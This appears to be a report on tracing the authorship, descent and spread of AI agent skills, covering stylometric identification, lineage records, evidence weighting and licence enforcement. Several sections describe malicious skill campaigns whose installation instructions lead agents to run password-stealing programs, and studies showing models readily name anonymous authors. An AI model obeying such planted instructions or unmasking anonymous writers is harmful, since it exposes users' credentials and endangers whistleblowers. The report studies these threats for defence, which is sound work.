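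5. Train the method on some of the tasks and models, and test it on others. Include a company that was absent from the training, and allow the answer "unknown".
6. Repeat the test after changing one word, after changing a quarter of the words, and after a full rewrite by another model.

This would produce 12,000 model-written skills, or 2,000 per company. Half of each company's skills would match the 1,000 training texts per family with which ATLAS did fairly well. The researchers should score the instructions and the scripts separately and compare every result with simple rules based on length and punctuation. They should also report how often the method wrongly names each company. To show that this happens less than once in a thousand cases, they would need to test about 3,000 skills from other sources and find no errors.

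### Recognising people

The same prompt can identify human authors. Desai and colleagues tested it on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had helped run the conference and did this test alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. When it also had the conference's public list of reviewers, it named the right one for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

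A model's ability to identify a writer depends most on how much of that person's writing it has already seen. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. Models were also asked to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0.

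Ana is an accountant who has published little, so she is fairly safe. Her skill also began as a draft by M, which makes her harder to identify. The models named the reviewer for at most 4% of the public peer reviews that another detector had labelled as AI-written. A programmer who blogs, answers questions online and writes skills by hand is much less safe. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum for C++ programmers, compared with 13% in one about anthropology.

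Having a model reword the text gives only partial protection. The researchers told Gemini 4 Argon to disguise each author's style while keeping the content, then repeated the test with Argon and Opus 5.5. For a set of reviews that had never been public with their authors' names, the success rate fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewording keeps the subject and the references, which can reveal the author. Fable 5.2 named 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. The equivalent in a skill might be a link to the author's other projects or an employer's internal rates.

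Desai and colleagues tested this defence only on people. If a model rewrites a skill, the new wording should point to that model, so Chloe's version would be traced to N, if it could be traced at all.

### The case against naming individuals

Some people have good reasons to publish a skill anonymously. A hospital clerk might write one that helps patients challenge unfair bills, and could lose their job if the hospital found out. Desai and colleagues worry particularly about whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. Only a provider can search its logs, and a court can oversee the search, but anyone can paste a skill into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them, so an author can't undo the exposure.

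Providers could have their models decline such requests, but the models now seldom do. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, and for only 14 when they used it through an API.

The method will also lead to false accusations. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, but at that rate a search of a million skills would confidently name the wrong person about 3,000 times. Those people would mostly be prolific writers, since a model can name only people who appear in its training data. If Ana's style resembled that of a well-known finance blogger, the model would name the blogger instead.

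Asking the model again is a useful but insufficient check. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for only a third of them. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. An accused person might not be able to repeat the test, because providers withdraw old models. Two of the models in Barkhordar and Thapa's study disappeared from the service the researchers were using before the study was finished.

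Somebody could also frame an author. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the account's name and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments. Among the accounts it knew well and had already recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the target in 45% of cases. An attacker could have a model write a malicious skill in the style of a famous programmer, and an investigator who relied on style might accuse the programmer.

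For these reasons, a registry shouldn't use style to name the people behind its skills, even if the method works on skills. If a skill has done serious harm, investigators could reasonably treat a name suggested by style as a lead and look for records that confirm it or clear the person. Attributing a skill to a company's models carries much less risk, because a wrong answer doesn't expose anyone and the company can check its own logs.

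## Mixed authorship, rebuilt skills and combined evidence

Even a perfect test of style would only show who wrote a skill's sentences. M wrote most of the sentences in Ana's skill, but Ana changed the procedure, so the question of who produced the skill has no single answer. The question gets harder when an agent merges several people's skills, or when someone rebuilds a skill without copying its text.

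### Ideas and prose

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates a document's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its prose (the words that express them). In a skill, the ideas are mainly the procedure: which checks to run, in what order and with what tolerance.

Their detector, IdeaLens, judges only the ideas. A language model first reduces a document to an outline that gives each item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description. For training, a model also reworded the outlines to remove the author's phrasing. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from each outline whether Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written prose, had labelled the original document human or AI. Little of the original wording remained, so the classifier had to rely mainly on the content.

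To test it, they had models write documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents as AI when the prompt gave only a topic, but 6.8% when it gave a full human outline. Pangram flagged 92.4% even with the full outline, since a model had still written the text. IdeaLens's rate fell most when the prompts began to specify what each part should contain. By that standard, Ana's request for a skill that checks supplier invoices was little more than a topic, and M supplied most of the procedure as well as the wording. The procedure would have been Ana's if she had dictated all five steps.

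The reverse case, a model's ideas in a person's words, is harder to detect. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories they hadn't seen. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories and Pangram flagged 8%. If Ana got a procedure from M and wrote it up herself, a watermark test would find nothing because M chose none of the words, but M's logs might still contain the procedure.

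IdeaLens would probably do worse on skills. Its training documents had at least 500 words, far more than Ana's skill, and checking an invoice leaves less room for invention than writing a story. Its only possible results are "human" and "AI", so even a correct result couldn't distinguish Ana from Ben, or M from N. General-purpose models have the same limitation when they judge ideas, although Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 correctly identified the ideas as human in 99% of texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas.

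A provider might instead estimate Ana's share of the work from how well her prompt predicts the final text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows that this measure is easy to manipulate. The researchers told models to copy a few random IDs from the prompt into the text. That alone made a request containing only a title look like a larger human contribution than a request containing the article's key ideas. The same articles could average 85% human or 15% human, depending on which prompt was on record. Skills would be especially prone to this error because they are full of unusual strings, such as file paths, that a model copies from a prompt.

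A record of each contribution would be more useful than a percentage. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) labels each insight in a peer review as human, AI or joint. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes describing the AI's role down to the paragraph. A skill's record would naturally be divided by step, with separate entries for procedure and wording. If Ana had described the check for repeated numbers to M and let M write the sentence, an Agent Trace record could credit the whole line to M.

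### Skills that agents merge and revise

An agent that maintains a library might combine Ana's invoice skill with David's, then revise the result after every failed run. Li points out that ordinary version control doesn't record which run or test justified a change. Agents can also split, rewrite and delete skills. Unless the system logs each of these operations, an investigator can't tell which earlier skill contributed what. As of May 2026, Li had found no system that fully logged them.

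Merging can also destroy evidence. AutoSkill, one system of this kind, prompts a model to produce a "semantic union" of two skills and to "remove case-specific entities and one-off facts", according to the prompt reproduced in *AgentStream* (2026). The model returns a name, a description, instructions, triggers and tags, with no field for the parent skills or their authors. *SkillComposer* (2026) likewise has a model merge two skills into a more general one. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) documents merges that removed or weakened task-specific details. Those details are often the best evidence of copying, because David is unlikely to have come up with the same ones independently.

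Other systems keep better records, though not always enough to trace a merged skill. *EvoSkill3D* (2026) stores each skill's parent ID and references to the evidence behind the skill, but allows only one parent per skill. *SkillVine* (2026) links each version of a whole library to the version it came from. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) creates skills partly by crossover, which combines material from existing skills, so a single link isn't enough. *Anything2Skill* (2026) merges overlapping skills into a primary one and keeps a version history with provenance logs. *SkillsVote* (2026) backs up a skill before editing it and archives the editing session, so an investigator could compare the versions.

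Credit is harder to divide when a skill has more contributors. *MultiEvoSkill* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system in which models from several companies propose edits to one skill, read each other's proposals and revise their own. Each edit includes a digest of the version it would change, along with its rationale and evidence. A later step merges the edits and may reword them. The system tests only the merged result, so a better score doesn't show which model's edit helped.

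In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead combine the experience of many users. Their agent groups sessions by the skill involved, looks for repeated successes and failures, and updates the skill for everyone. They tested this with eight simultaneous users over six simulated days. The metadata they list for each session covers the skills used, any tool errors and a rough quality score, but not the user's identity. The stored sessions might still identify the users, but someone with only the finished skill couldn't tell whose experience changed it.

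A useful record of a merge between Ana's and David's skills might look like this invented one:

```
operation:  merge
parents:    ana/invoice-check     sha256 4be1...
            david/invoice-audit   sha256 8f20...
model:      model-n
steps:      1 both; 2-4 ana; 5 david
reason:     12 failed runs, 3-9 November
```

The library's software would have to write this at the moment of merging, since nobody could reliably recover the "steps" line afterwards.

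### Skills rebuilt from behaviour

The *Daydreaming* attack showed that someone can rebuild a skill from an agent's visible behaviour without copying the skill's text. The rebuilt version would lack Ana's signature and any wording that M had watermarked. Its procedure might match Ana's, but David's procedure might also match hers.

The four questions about origin now have these answers:

| Case | Account that published it | Source of the wording | Earlier skill | Whose copy leaked |
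|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's procedure, M's wording | Ana's | M | None | A buyer's, if the copies carried codes |
| M's procedure, Ana's wording | Ana's | Ana | None | A buyer's, if the copies carried codes |
| Agent's merger of two skills | The account that released the merger | The merging model, plus any sentences it kept | Ana's and David's | Unclear unless a code survived the merger |
| Skill rebuilt from behaviour | The rebuilder's | The rebuilder or their model | Depends on the criterion for descent | Nobody's, since no copy leaked |

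### Two criteria for descent

A skill can count as descended from Ana's either because an unbroken chain of copying and editing connects them (continuity) or because it still contains enough of her wording, code or procedure (similarity). The two criteria usually give the same result, as they do for Ben's one-word change.

Continuity and similarity can give different results after many small edits. Suppose Ana's skill file has five steps, and each of five revisions replaces one of the original steps with a new one. Each version shares four steps with the one before it, out of six distinct steps across the two, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The original and the second revision score 3/7, or 0.43, and the original and the fifth revision score zero. By continuity, the fifth revision is a descendant of the original, but comparing the two for similarity doesn't link them, even though similarity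 links each version to the next.

An evolving library can reach this point without anyone intending it. Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, had agents learn skills for desktop programs over repeated rounds. Their unusually good records include a permanent label on each skill for the task that gave rise to it, and a Git commit for each accepted edit naming the task that prompted it. But a model writes a complete new document for every edit, and Git would connect a skill's last version to its first even if no sentence had survived. One skill for the image editor GIMP was edited repeatedly while the agents completed its original task in only 2 of 35 rounds.

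A rebuilt skill creates the opposite disagreement, because it may closely match Ana's procedure even though no chain of copied files leads back to her file. The chardet dispute had elements of both problems, since one side pointed to the rewriters' exposure to the old code and the other to how little of that code remained.

Continuity is the better definition of descent, because provenance is a history and two skills can match by chance. Similarity is evidence of that history when records are missing. But continuity alone is a poor basis for demanding payment or removing a skill. After ten rounds of merging pairs of skills, one skill could descend from 1,024 original skills and retain nothing from most of them. If somebody finds a dangerous instruction in Ana's skill, a registry can use the chain of descent to find other versions to check, but it should remove only those that still contain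 the instruction.

### Combining evidence

An investigator will often have several weak clues and no complete chain. Each clue has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if the skill derives from Ana's, divided by the probability of seeing it if the skill doesn't. For evidence E,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | derived) / P(E | not derived).

Suppose one in 100 invoice skills derives from Ana's, and a test flags 98% of derived skills and 2% of the others. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49. The posterior odds are therefore 49 to 99, a probability of about 33%. In a collection of 10,000 invoice skills, the test would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 198.

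If a second test is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, Ana can multiply the odds by 49 again, and two positive results raise the probability to about 96%. But if half of the 198 wrongly flagged skills use a standard template that misleads both tests, both would flag about 96 derived skills and at least 99 unrelated ones, so the probability would be no more than about 49%.

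A rewrite causes a different error, because it can make both tests miss the same derived skill. Suppose copiers lightly edited 50 of 100 derived skills and completely rewrote the other 50. A wording test and a code test each catch all the lightly edited skills but only 10 of the rewritten ones, so each misses 80% of the rewritten skills. Even if the tests are otherwise independent, both will miss 80% of 80% of those 50, or 32 skills. Multiplying their overall miss rates, 40% by 40%, gives only 16 skills, which is too low because all the misses are among the rewritten ones.

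This matters when Ana suspects that Chloe's skill derives from hers and both tests find nothing. Suppose Ana started with even odds and each test wrongly flags 2% of unrelated skills. Multiplying the two results as if they were independent would give a 14% chance that she is right. The correct figure is 25%, because a single rewrite could make both tests miss the connection.

The correct likelihood ratio for the second result takes the first into account:

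P(E₂ | E₁, derived) / P(E₂ | E₁, not derived).

The simplest approach is to treat the two tests as one and count how often each combination of results occurs among skills of known origin. Across its derived pairs, *SkillTrace* found a correlation of 0.76 between the similarity scores for wording and code, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. When the copier had reused only part of a skill, the correlation was 0.15. The right adjustment for the dependence between the tests therefore varies with how people copy, which Ana may not know.

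Real tests can also be much weaker than the one in the example. SkillTrace flagged 78% of full rewrites and 12% of its clean-room controls, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.5. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a positive result would raise the probability to only about 6%.

Ana also has to check that her clues are all relevant to the same question. M's watermark in a stranger's invoice skill is good evidence that M wrote the wording, but it barely changes the odds that the skill derives from Ana's, because M drafts invoice skills for many people. The most useful addition to a similarity score is evidence that rewriting can't weaken, such as a log of Chloe giving N the text of Ben's file.

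## Monitoring how skills spread

Ana has been investigating one suspicious skill at a time. A registry or a company's security team may need to know how far a skill has spread and which versions are still in use.

### Copies, derivatives and uses

A skill spreads when people copy its folder or make derivatives of it, and when agents use it for tasks. The amounts of copying, adaptation and use can differ greatly. Agents might run one skill thousands of times a day from a single copy on a company's server, while another skill has 500 copies that nobody opens. A full account of a skill's spread would cover all three and show which users, organisations and models were involved.

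Copies of a skill are hard to count because, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness*, installing a skill means copying it to where the agent looks for skills. The agent can then use it without contacting the registry again. Registries count installs rather than people. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of malicious skills with more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, but the researchers don't know how many people that represents.

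### What a lineage graph would contain

A lineage graph is a map of which skills came from which. Each point is one version of a skill, identified by its digest, and each line leads from a version to another that somebody made from it. For the invoice skill, the lines might be:

| From | To | Operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Ben's | Copy with one edit | Digests of totals.py and tax.md match |
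| Ben's | Chloe's | Rewrite | N's logs |
| Ana's and David's | A company's combined skill | Merge | The library's own record |

Li proposes ten operations for describing changes to skill libraries. Several, such as merge, split and rewrite, would work as labels in the graph. The graph also needs dates, accounts and separate records of which model and organisation ran each version.

Each line should also carry an estimate of how reliable it is, because a match between digests is far stronger evidence than a similarity score just above a threshold. The chance of error grows with each link in a chain. If three links are each 90% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is only about 73% likely to be right.

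With such a graph, Ana could find the versions that inherit a mistake. Suppose her fourth step turns out to hold bills that should be paid when two suppliers use the same invoice number. She could follow the lines forward from her version to Ben's, Chloe's and the combined skill. A search for her sentence would miss Chloe's version, which has the same mistake in different words.

### Skills written by one model and run by another

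The graph should record both the model that wrote a skill and the model that runs it, because a skill's results depend on both. In the latest results from *SkillsBench* (2026), which cover 87 tasks, the gain from carefully prepared skills ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

*SkillRevise* (2026) has the clearest evidence that a skill written by one model can help another. The researchers took finished skills produced by GPT-5.5, installed them unchanged for four other models, and ran 57 tasks:

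| Model running the skill | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.6% | 47.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 28.1% | 33.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.5% | 19.3% | 45.6% |

Success roughly doubled for three of the four. GPT-5.5 had already solved all of these tasks, though, so the gains would probably be smaller on a new set of tasks.

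*Work2Skill* (2026) tested the effect of the author more directly. GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills, and each model then ran both sets on 64 tasks. GPT-5.5's skills did better whichever model ran them. When GPT-5.5 ran both sets, its own skills succeeded 9.4 percentage points more often than Qwen's. Two skills for the same job can therefore differ in value because of which model wrote them, even if the files look similar to a user.

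A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better skills. In *WikiSkill* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote skills for answering questions about long documents. The skills lowered the small model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%, partly because stronger models follow long procedures more reliably.

The reverse problem, that skills written for strong models can make weaker ones perform worse, matters more for companies that run cheap models. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models skills that had worked well for strong ones. In six of eight cases, the weaker model did worse than with no skill. With Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, for example, gpt-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The researchers attribute this to skills leaving out steps, such as checking the finished file, that a strong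 model takes without being told.

gpt-5.4 then compared the strong and weak models' runs and wrote the missing steps into the skill. The older gpt-4.1-mini passed 15.5% of the same spreadsheet tasks with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the adapted one. The adapted skill also raised the strong model's pass rate from 67.5% to at least 76.5%.

It would be useful to know how often people run skills written by strong models on weak ones, but no registry can tell from its downloads. The provider of the model that runs a skill could find out, because the text of SKILL.md becomes part of the prompt. But the provider would have to search its customers' prompts, which raises the same privacy problems as searching their outputs.

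### How investigators linked the ClawHavoc skills

Malicious skills are a good practical test of monitoring because investigators have a strong incentive to find every copy. In early 2026, the security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones and assigned 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as products such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube tools. Each had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

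Koi grouped the skills by their nearly identical methods, and its report names none of the ClawHub accounts that published them. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) traced 386 skills to seven accounts, one of which had published 354. The account name was enough to connect most of the skills, but it couldn't connect the seven accounts to one another. The researchers connected the accounts because their skills used the same control server. They also linked two of the accounts because one account's skills downloaded files from the other's GitHub page. Git's authorship records were no help with the first wave, because ClawHub's own automated account had made every commit.

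The wording made the skills easy to find. The busiest account published 28 versions of one "auto-updater" under names that differed only in their random endings. In an October conference talk, Fagan (2026) argued that document similarity alone can expose such mass production, and reported finding no documentation of a similarity check at upload for any of the marketplaces studied. Similar wording is poor evidence of who is responsible, though, because attackers can copy harmless skills, as the ClawHavoc attackers did.

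The shared server is the best evidence of a single actor, but investigators disagreed about which skills belonged to the campaign. Koi left three skills out of ClawHavoc because they used a different fake program, even though its own analysis shows that one of their installation commands contacts the same server. OpenSourceMalware included them. Koi identified the malware as Atomic Stealer, while OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a new strain of NovaStealer. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month, so two skills that install it may have different owners.

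Counting by account can also include non-malicious skills. OpenSourceMalware's total of 386 appears to include a Tesla skill because one of the seven accounts had published it, even though OpenSourceMalware's own list marks it as not malicious. None of this evidence identified the people behind the accounts.

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, published in May 2026, reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, after its researchers removed many false positives. This is a total for both registries, so it doesn't show how many skills any one actor published.

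### Removing a skill and its copies

A registry can remove its own listing quickly, but recalling a skill would also mean reaching the copies and derivatives. The malicious family on skills.sh shows the difference. It began as an exact copy of the skills for Paperclip, a genuine AI tool, and people were installing it by 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added the same file of installation instructions in seven places, telling agents to download and run a program that stole login details.

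Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours after Zenity Labs reported the skills. But Zenity Labs warns that copies may remain in other repositories, catalogues and users' computers. Anyone who had already installed the skills had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

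ClawHub had a similar problem in February. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found that a renamed variant of one malicious skill was still active, with nearly 100 installs, after the registry had removed the original. OpenSourceMalware found most of the ClawHavoc skills still available in the project's public GitHub repository, including some by publishers whose accounts ClawHub had deleted.

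A lineage graph would make such a clean-up more precise. A copy of one of the Paperclip skill folders made on 8 July had no malicious instructions, but a copy made on 12 July could have them. The seven added files were identical, so one digest would find every exact copy of them. It would miss reworded versions, but those still have to send the agent to a server the attacker controls, and investigators can search for that server's address. Attackers can change the address too, and on 30 July this attacker moved part of the operation to a new address under the same domain name.

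Koi released Clawdex, a skill that comes closer to a recall by checking a user's installed skills against a list of known malicious ones. It helps only people who install it, and only with skills that Koi has already flagged. ClawHub could go further, because its installer already saves a record on the user's computer of where each skill came from. The installer could compare that record with a recall list each time the user ran it. This would warn people who installed Ana's skill from ClawHub, but it wouldn't reach anyone who got the folder from a colleague.

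Including derivatives in a recall is harder. If Ana's skill had a dangerous flaw, ClawHub would have to decide which other listings derive from it. Without records, it would have to rely on a similarity detector, which makes mistakes.

### Correcting a count for detector errors

Those mistakes also distort any estimate of how far a skill has spread. Suppose a detector catches a share r of true derivatives and wrongly flags a share q of unrelated skills. If the true share of derivatives is p, the share it flags will be

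f = rp + q(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (f − q) / (r − q).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For SkillTrace, r is about 0.88 and q is about 0.10 among skills for the same job. If ClawHub used SkillTrace to compare Ana's skill with 1,000 other invoice skills and it flagged 200, the corrected share of derivatives would be (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.88 − 0.10), or about 13%. That is roughly 128 skills, of which SkillTrace would have found about 113, while wrongly flagging about 87 others. If it flagged only 100, the corrected share would be zero, because it would flag about that many even if nobody had copied Ana's skill.

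The correction gives a better total but doesn't show which flags are wrong. It is also sensitive to the error rates. The estimate of 13% would fall to about 10.5% if the false-positive rate were 12%, as in SkillTrace's clean-room test, and rise to 18% if the rate were 5%.

This is a particular problem when tracking changes over time. If the share of flagged skills rose from 12% to 14%, the corrected estimate would roughly double, from 2.6% to 5.1%. But a popular new template that made unrelated skills look more alike could cause the same rise with no extra copying. A registry would need to remeasure the detector's error rates regularly on skills of known origin.

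Counts of malicious skills need the same care, especially when they are rare. Koi's audit found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that by July the security firm ESET had examined about 900,000 skills and judged more than 3,000 malicious. At that rate, about one in 300, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless skills would produce about three false alarms for every malicious skill it found.

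Pandey and colleagues' scanner marked about one in twenty of 6,309 listings as a threat, or roughly 315. They read a random sample of 140 listings that the scanner had passed and found no threats, so probably at most 2.1% of all the listings it passed, or about 126, were threats. They had not finished reviewing the flagged listings, so they give no figure for how many of the 315 were real threats. The true number of threats among all the listings could therefore be as high as about 440 or far below 315.

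### What stays invisible

No correction can account for skills that the detector never examined. Public counts omit skills kept in private repositories, company catalogues and laptop folders, along with any others that nobody published. If a company made forty private adaptations of Ana's skill, a search of every public registry would find none of them.

The company might not know about them either. In JFrog's survey, 18% of organisations had no policies for the editor extensions and MCP servers their developers use, or didn't enforce the ones they had. Skills are at least as easy to add, since a developer only has to copy a folder.

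Running a malicious skill can leave traces in network logs, even if the skill is stored in a private folder. Zenity Labs advises companies to search their logs for requests to the attacker's server. An ordinary skill like Ana's contacts no such server, so this search would not find her private copies.

The skills missing from public data probably also differ from the public ones. A company that adapts a strong model's skill for a cheaper model does so for its own use and has little reason to publish the result. Public data may therefore be least informative about how skills spread from strong models to weak ones.

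## Enforcing rules on who may use a skill

Finding a copy of a skill helps with enforcement only if some rule forbids its holder to have or use it. Sellers, employers, registries and model providers all set such access rules, but each rule binds different people:

| Rule | Who sets it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The skill's owner | Buyers, and anyone who copies material that copyright protects |
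| Approved list | An employer | Its staff |
| Listing policy | A registry | People who publish there |
| Terms of service | A model provider | Its customers and their users |
| Restricted release | A model provider | The organisations it admits |

### Licences and listing policies

Many of Anthropic's own skills are open source, but it describes the ones that create Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files as "source-available, not open source". Their licence prohibits extraction, derivatives and distribution, according to *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list (Duan, 2026). Anyone can read these skills, but republishing an edited copy, as Ben did with Ana's, would breach the licence.

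A licence can also tie a file to one company's models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow customers to use certain downloaded packages, code and other materials only with OpenAI's services, unless an open-source licence gives them wider rights. If OpenAI supplied a skill on these terms, running it on a rival's model would breach them.

Sellers can lose control of a skill through the platform they choose. Under the same terms, anyone who shares a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) gives its users a licence to copy and adapt any of its instructions that appear in its answers. If Ana offered her invoice skill as a GPT and a stranger got it to print the instructions, the stranger could claim to have permission to reuse them.

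Registries mostly control what they list. Anthropic requires skill folders in its directory not to infringe other people's intellectual property and to comply with its policy on supported countries. It also bans skills that "direct Claude to dynamically pull behavioral instructions from external sources", which would exclude the web-design skill in AIR's experiment. Anthropic can remove a skill that breaks these rules, but it isn't obliged to monitor listings.

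### What model providers' terms cover

Model providers give customers broad rights over the text their models generate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the customer "owns its Outputs", and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) assign users whatever rights Anthropic has in their outputs, "if any". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) have a similar clause.

The main exceptions protect the provider from competitors. Anthropic's business customers may not use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids training any AI model on outputs without permission. OpenAI's users may not use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

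Loading a Claude-written skill into a rival model probably breaks none of these rules, because the skill becomes part of the prompt and the model's weights don't change. Training a model on thousands of such skills would break the rules. It is less clear whether a company may use Claude to write skills for a rival assistant, because Anthropic's ban covers competing products as well as models.

Regional limits apply to the services too. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. But a company in China that downloads a Claude-written skill from GitHub and runs it on its own model hasn't used Anthropic's services.

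### A skill that leaves a restricted programme

Providers offer some models and capabilities only to approved customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow such programmes, and Anthropic has extended one of them, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Suppose Dana, a security engineer at an approved company, asks a restricted model, R, for a skill that finds weaknesses in network software, then publishes it. Eli, whom R's access programme would never have admitted, downloads the skill and runs it on an open-weight model at home. The skill might give Eli's model some of R's ability, since skills written by GPT-5.5 roughly doubled the success of three other models.

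Anthropic's public terms would apply to Dana but not to Eli. The Usage Policy covers "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", and Eli submits none. The Commercial Terms bind only the parties and their successors. Dana would break the rules by distributing malicious code, but a skill for auditing software isn't necessarily malicious. Programmes can have additional terms, which might forbid participants from publishing skills, though it is unclear whether any do. Eli wouldn't be a party to those terms either.

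Copyright can bind people who never agreed to a contract, but Anthropic would have no copyright in R to enforce against Eli, because it assigns its rights in the output to the customer, here Dana's company. The assignment depends on the customer's compliance with the terms, so a breach might undo it, but R's text may have no copyright in the first place. Eli could be stopped only if a law restricted the skill itself, or if Dana's company held a copyright and chose to enforce it.

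### Would better attribution make the rules enforceable?

A supporter of attribution could argue that these rules would work if investigators could reliably tell where a skill came from. The argument needs five premises:

1. Skills from a restricted source carry evidence of their origin.
2. The evidence survives editing.
3. Somebody checks for it.
4. The checker refuses skills without acceptable evidence.
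5. The rule applies to the person using the skill.

A weakness in any premise limits the whole scheme. If each of the five held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the scheme would stop only about a third of forbidden uses (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

If Dana wrote up R's procedure in her own words, she could avoid leaving any evidence in the file, though R's provider might still have a record of her session. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs even if the customer's contract otherwise limits retention. A restricted programme also has far fewer customers than a public service, so a search of its logs would produce fewer false matches. This is a good reply, but the evidence would then be in the provider's records instead of the skill, and a registry or employer can't check those records.

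Editing seriously weakens evidence in the text, since a full rewrite can remove a generation watermark and any edit breaks a digest match. But many copiers are as careless as Ben, and comparing two suspicious skills can still expose most full rewrites. Such evidence may be enough for a seller who wants to deter casual copying, but it is much less useful for restricting dangerous capabilities, because the people it is meant to stop have the most reason to rewrite the file.

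Nobody checks which skills Eli loads on a laptop at home. Employers and hosted services can check automatically, and they may cover a large share of ordinary use. But a hosted service would have to inspect its customers' prompts to find forbidden skills, which would reduce their privacy.

Refusing skills that lack evidence of their origin would block nearly everything on a public registry, including skills that people wrote by hand. A company can work around this by reviewing and signing the few hundred skills its staff need, but doing the same for a registry with a million listings would make publication very slow.

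The last premise fails for Eli, who has no contract with anyone involved. It holds for employees and sometimes for someone who copies a skill. If model N was Claude and Chloe used it to infringe Ana's copyright, Chloe broke Anthropic's rule against using its products to infringe intellectual property. Anthropic could suspend her account even though she never accepted Ana's licence.

All five premises can hold inside one company, but they are unlikely to hold together on the open web.

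### Publication, loading and audit

A rule can take effect when someone publishes a skill, when an agent loads it, or during a later audit:

| Checkpoint | Main advantage | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Stops a skill before it spreads | Publish somewhere else |
| Loading | Stops the skill from running | Use a personal computer |
| Audit | Leaves time to examine logs and compare files | Delete the skill first, or keep it private |

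A check before loading is particularly valuable because agents can read a skill as soon as it reaches the right folder. Microsoft's *Security Model* for Agent Package Manager (APM), a tool for installing skills and other agent settings, says, "File presence IS execution." According to Microsoft's *Governance Overview*, APM checks a company's policy before it writes any files, then repeats the checks when a developer proposes a change to shared code.

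Suppose a company called Harbour buys Ana's skill. Its policy might include:

```
enforcement: block
dependencies:
  allow:
    - harbour/*
    - ana/*
  deny:
    - "*/legacy-*"
```

APM would install packages from Harbour and Ana, except those whose names begin with "legacy-". A team inside Harbour can add its own policy, but only to make the rules stricter. Microsoft's *apm-policy.yml schema* specifies that allow lists intersect and deny lists add up, so when both levels set an allow list,

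permitted = (A₁ ∩ A₂) \ (D₁ ∪ D₂),

where A₁ and D₁ are what the company allows and denies, and A₂ and D₂ are what the team allows and denies. If the team allows ana/* and ben/*, only ana/* remains.

Ben can't get around this policy by opening another account, because the new name won't be on the list either. If Harbour instead allowed everything except ben/*, he could get around the policy with a new account.

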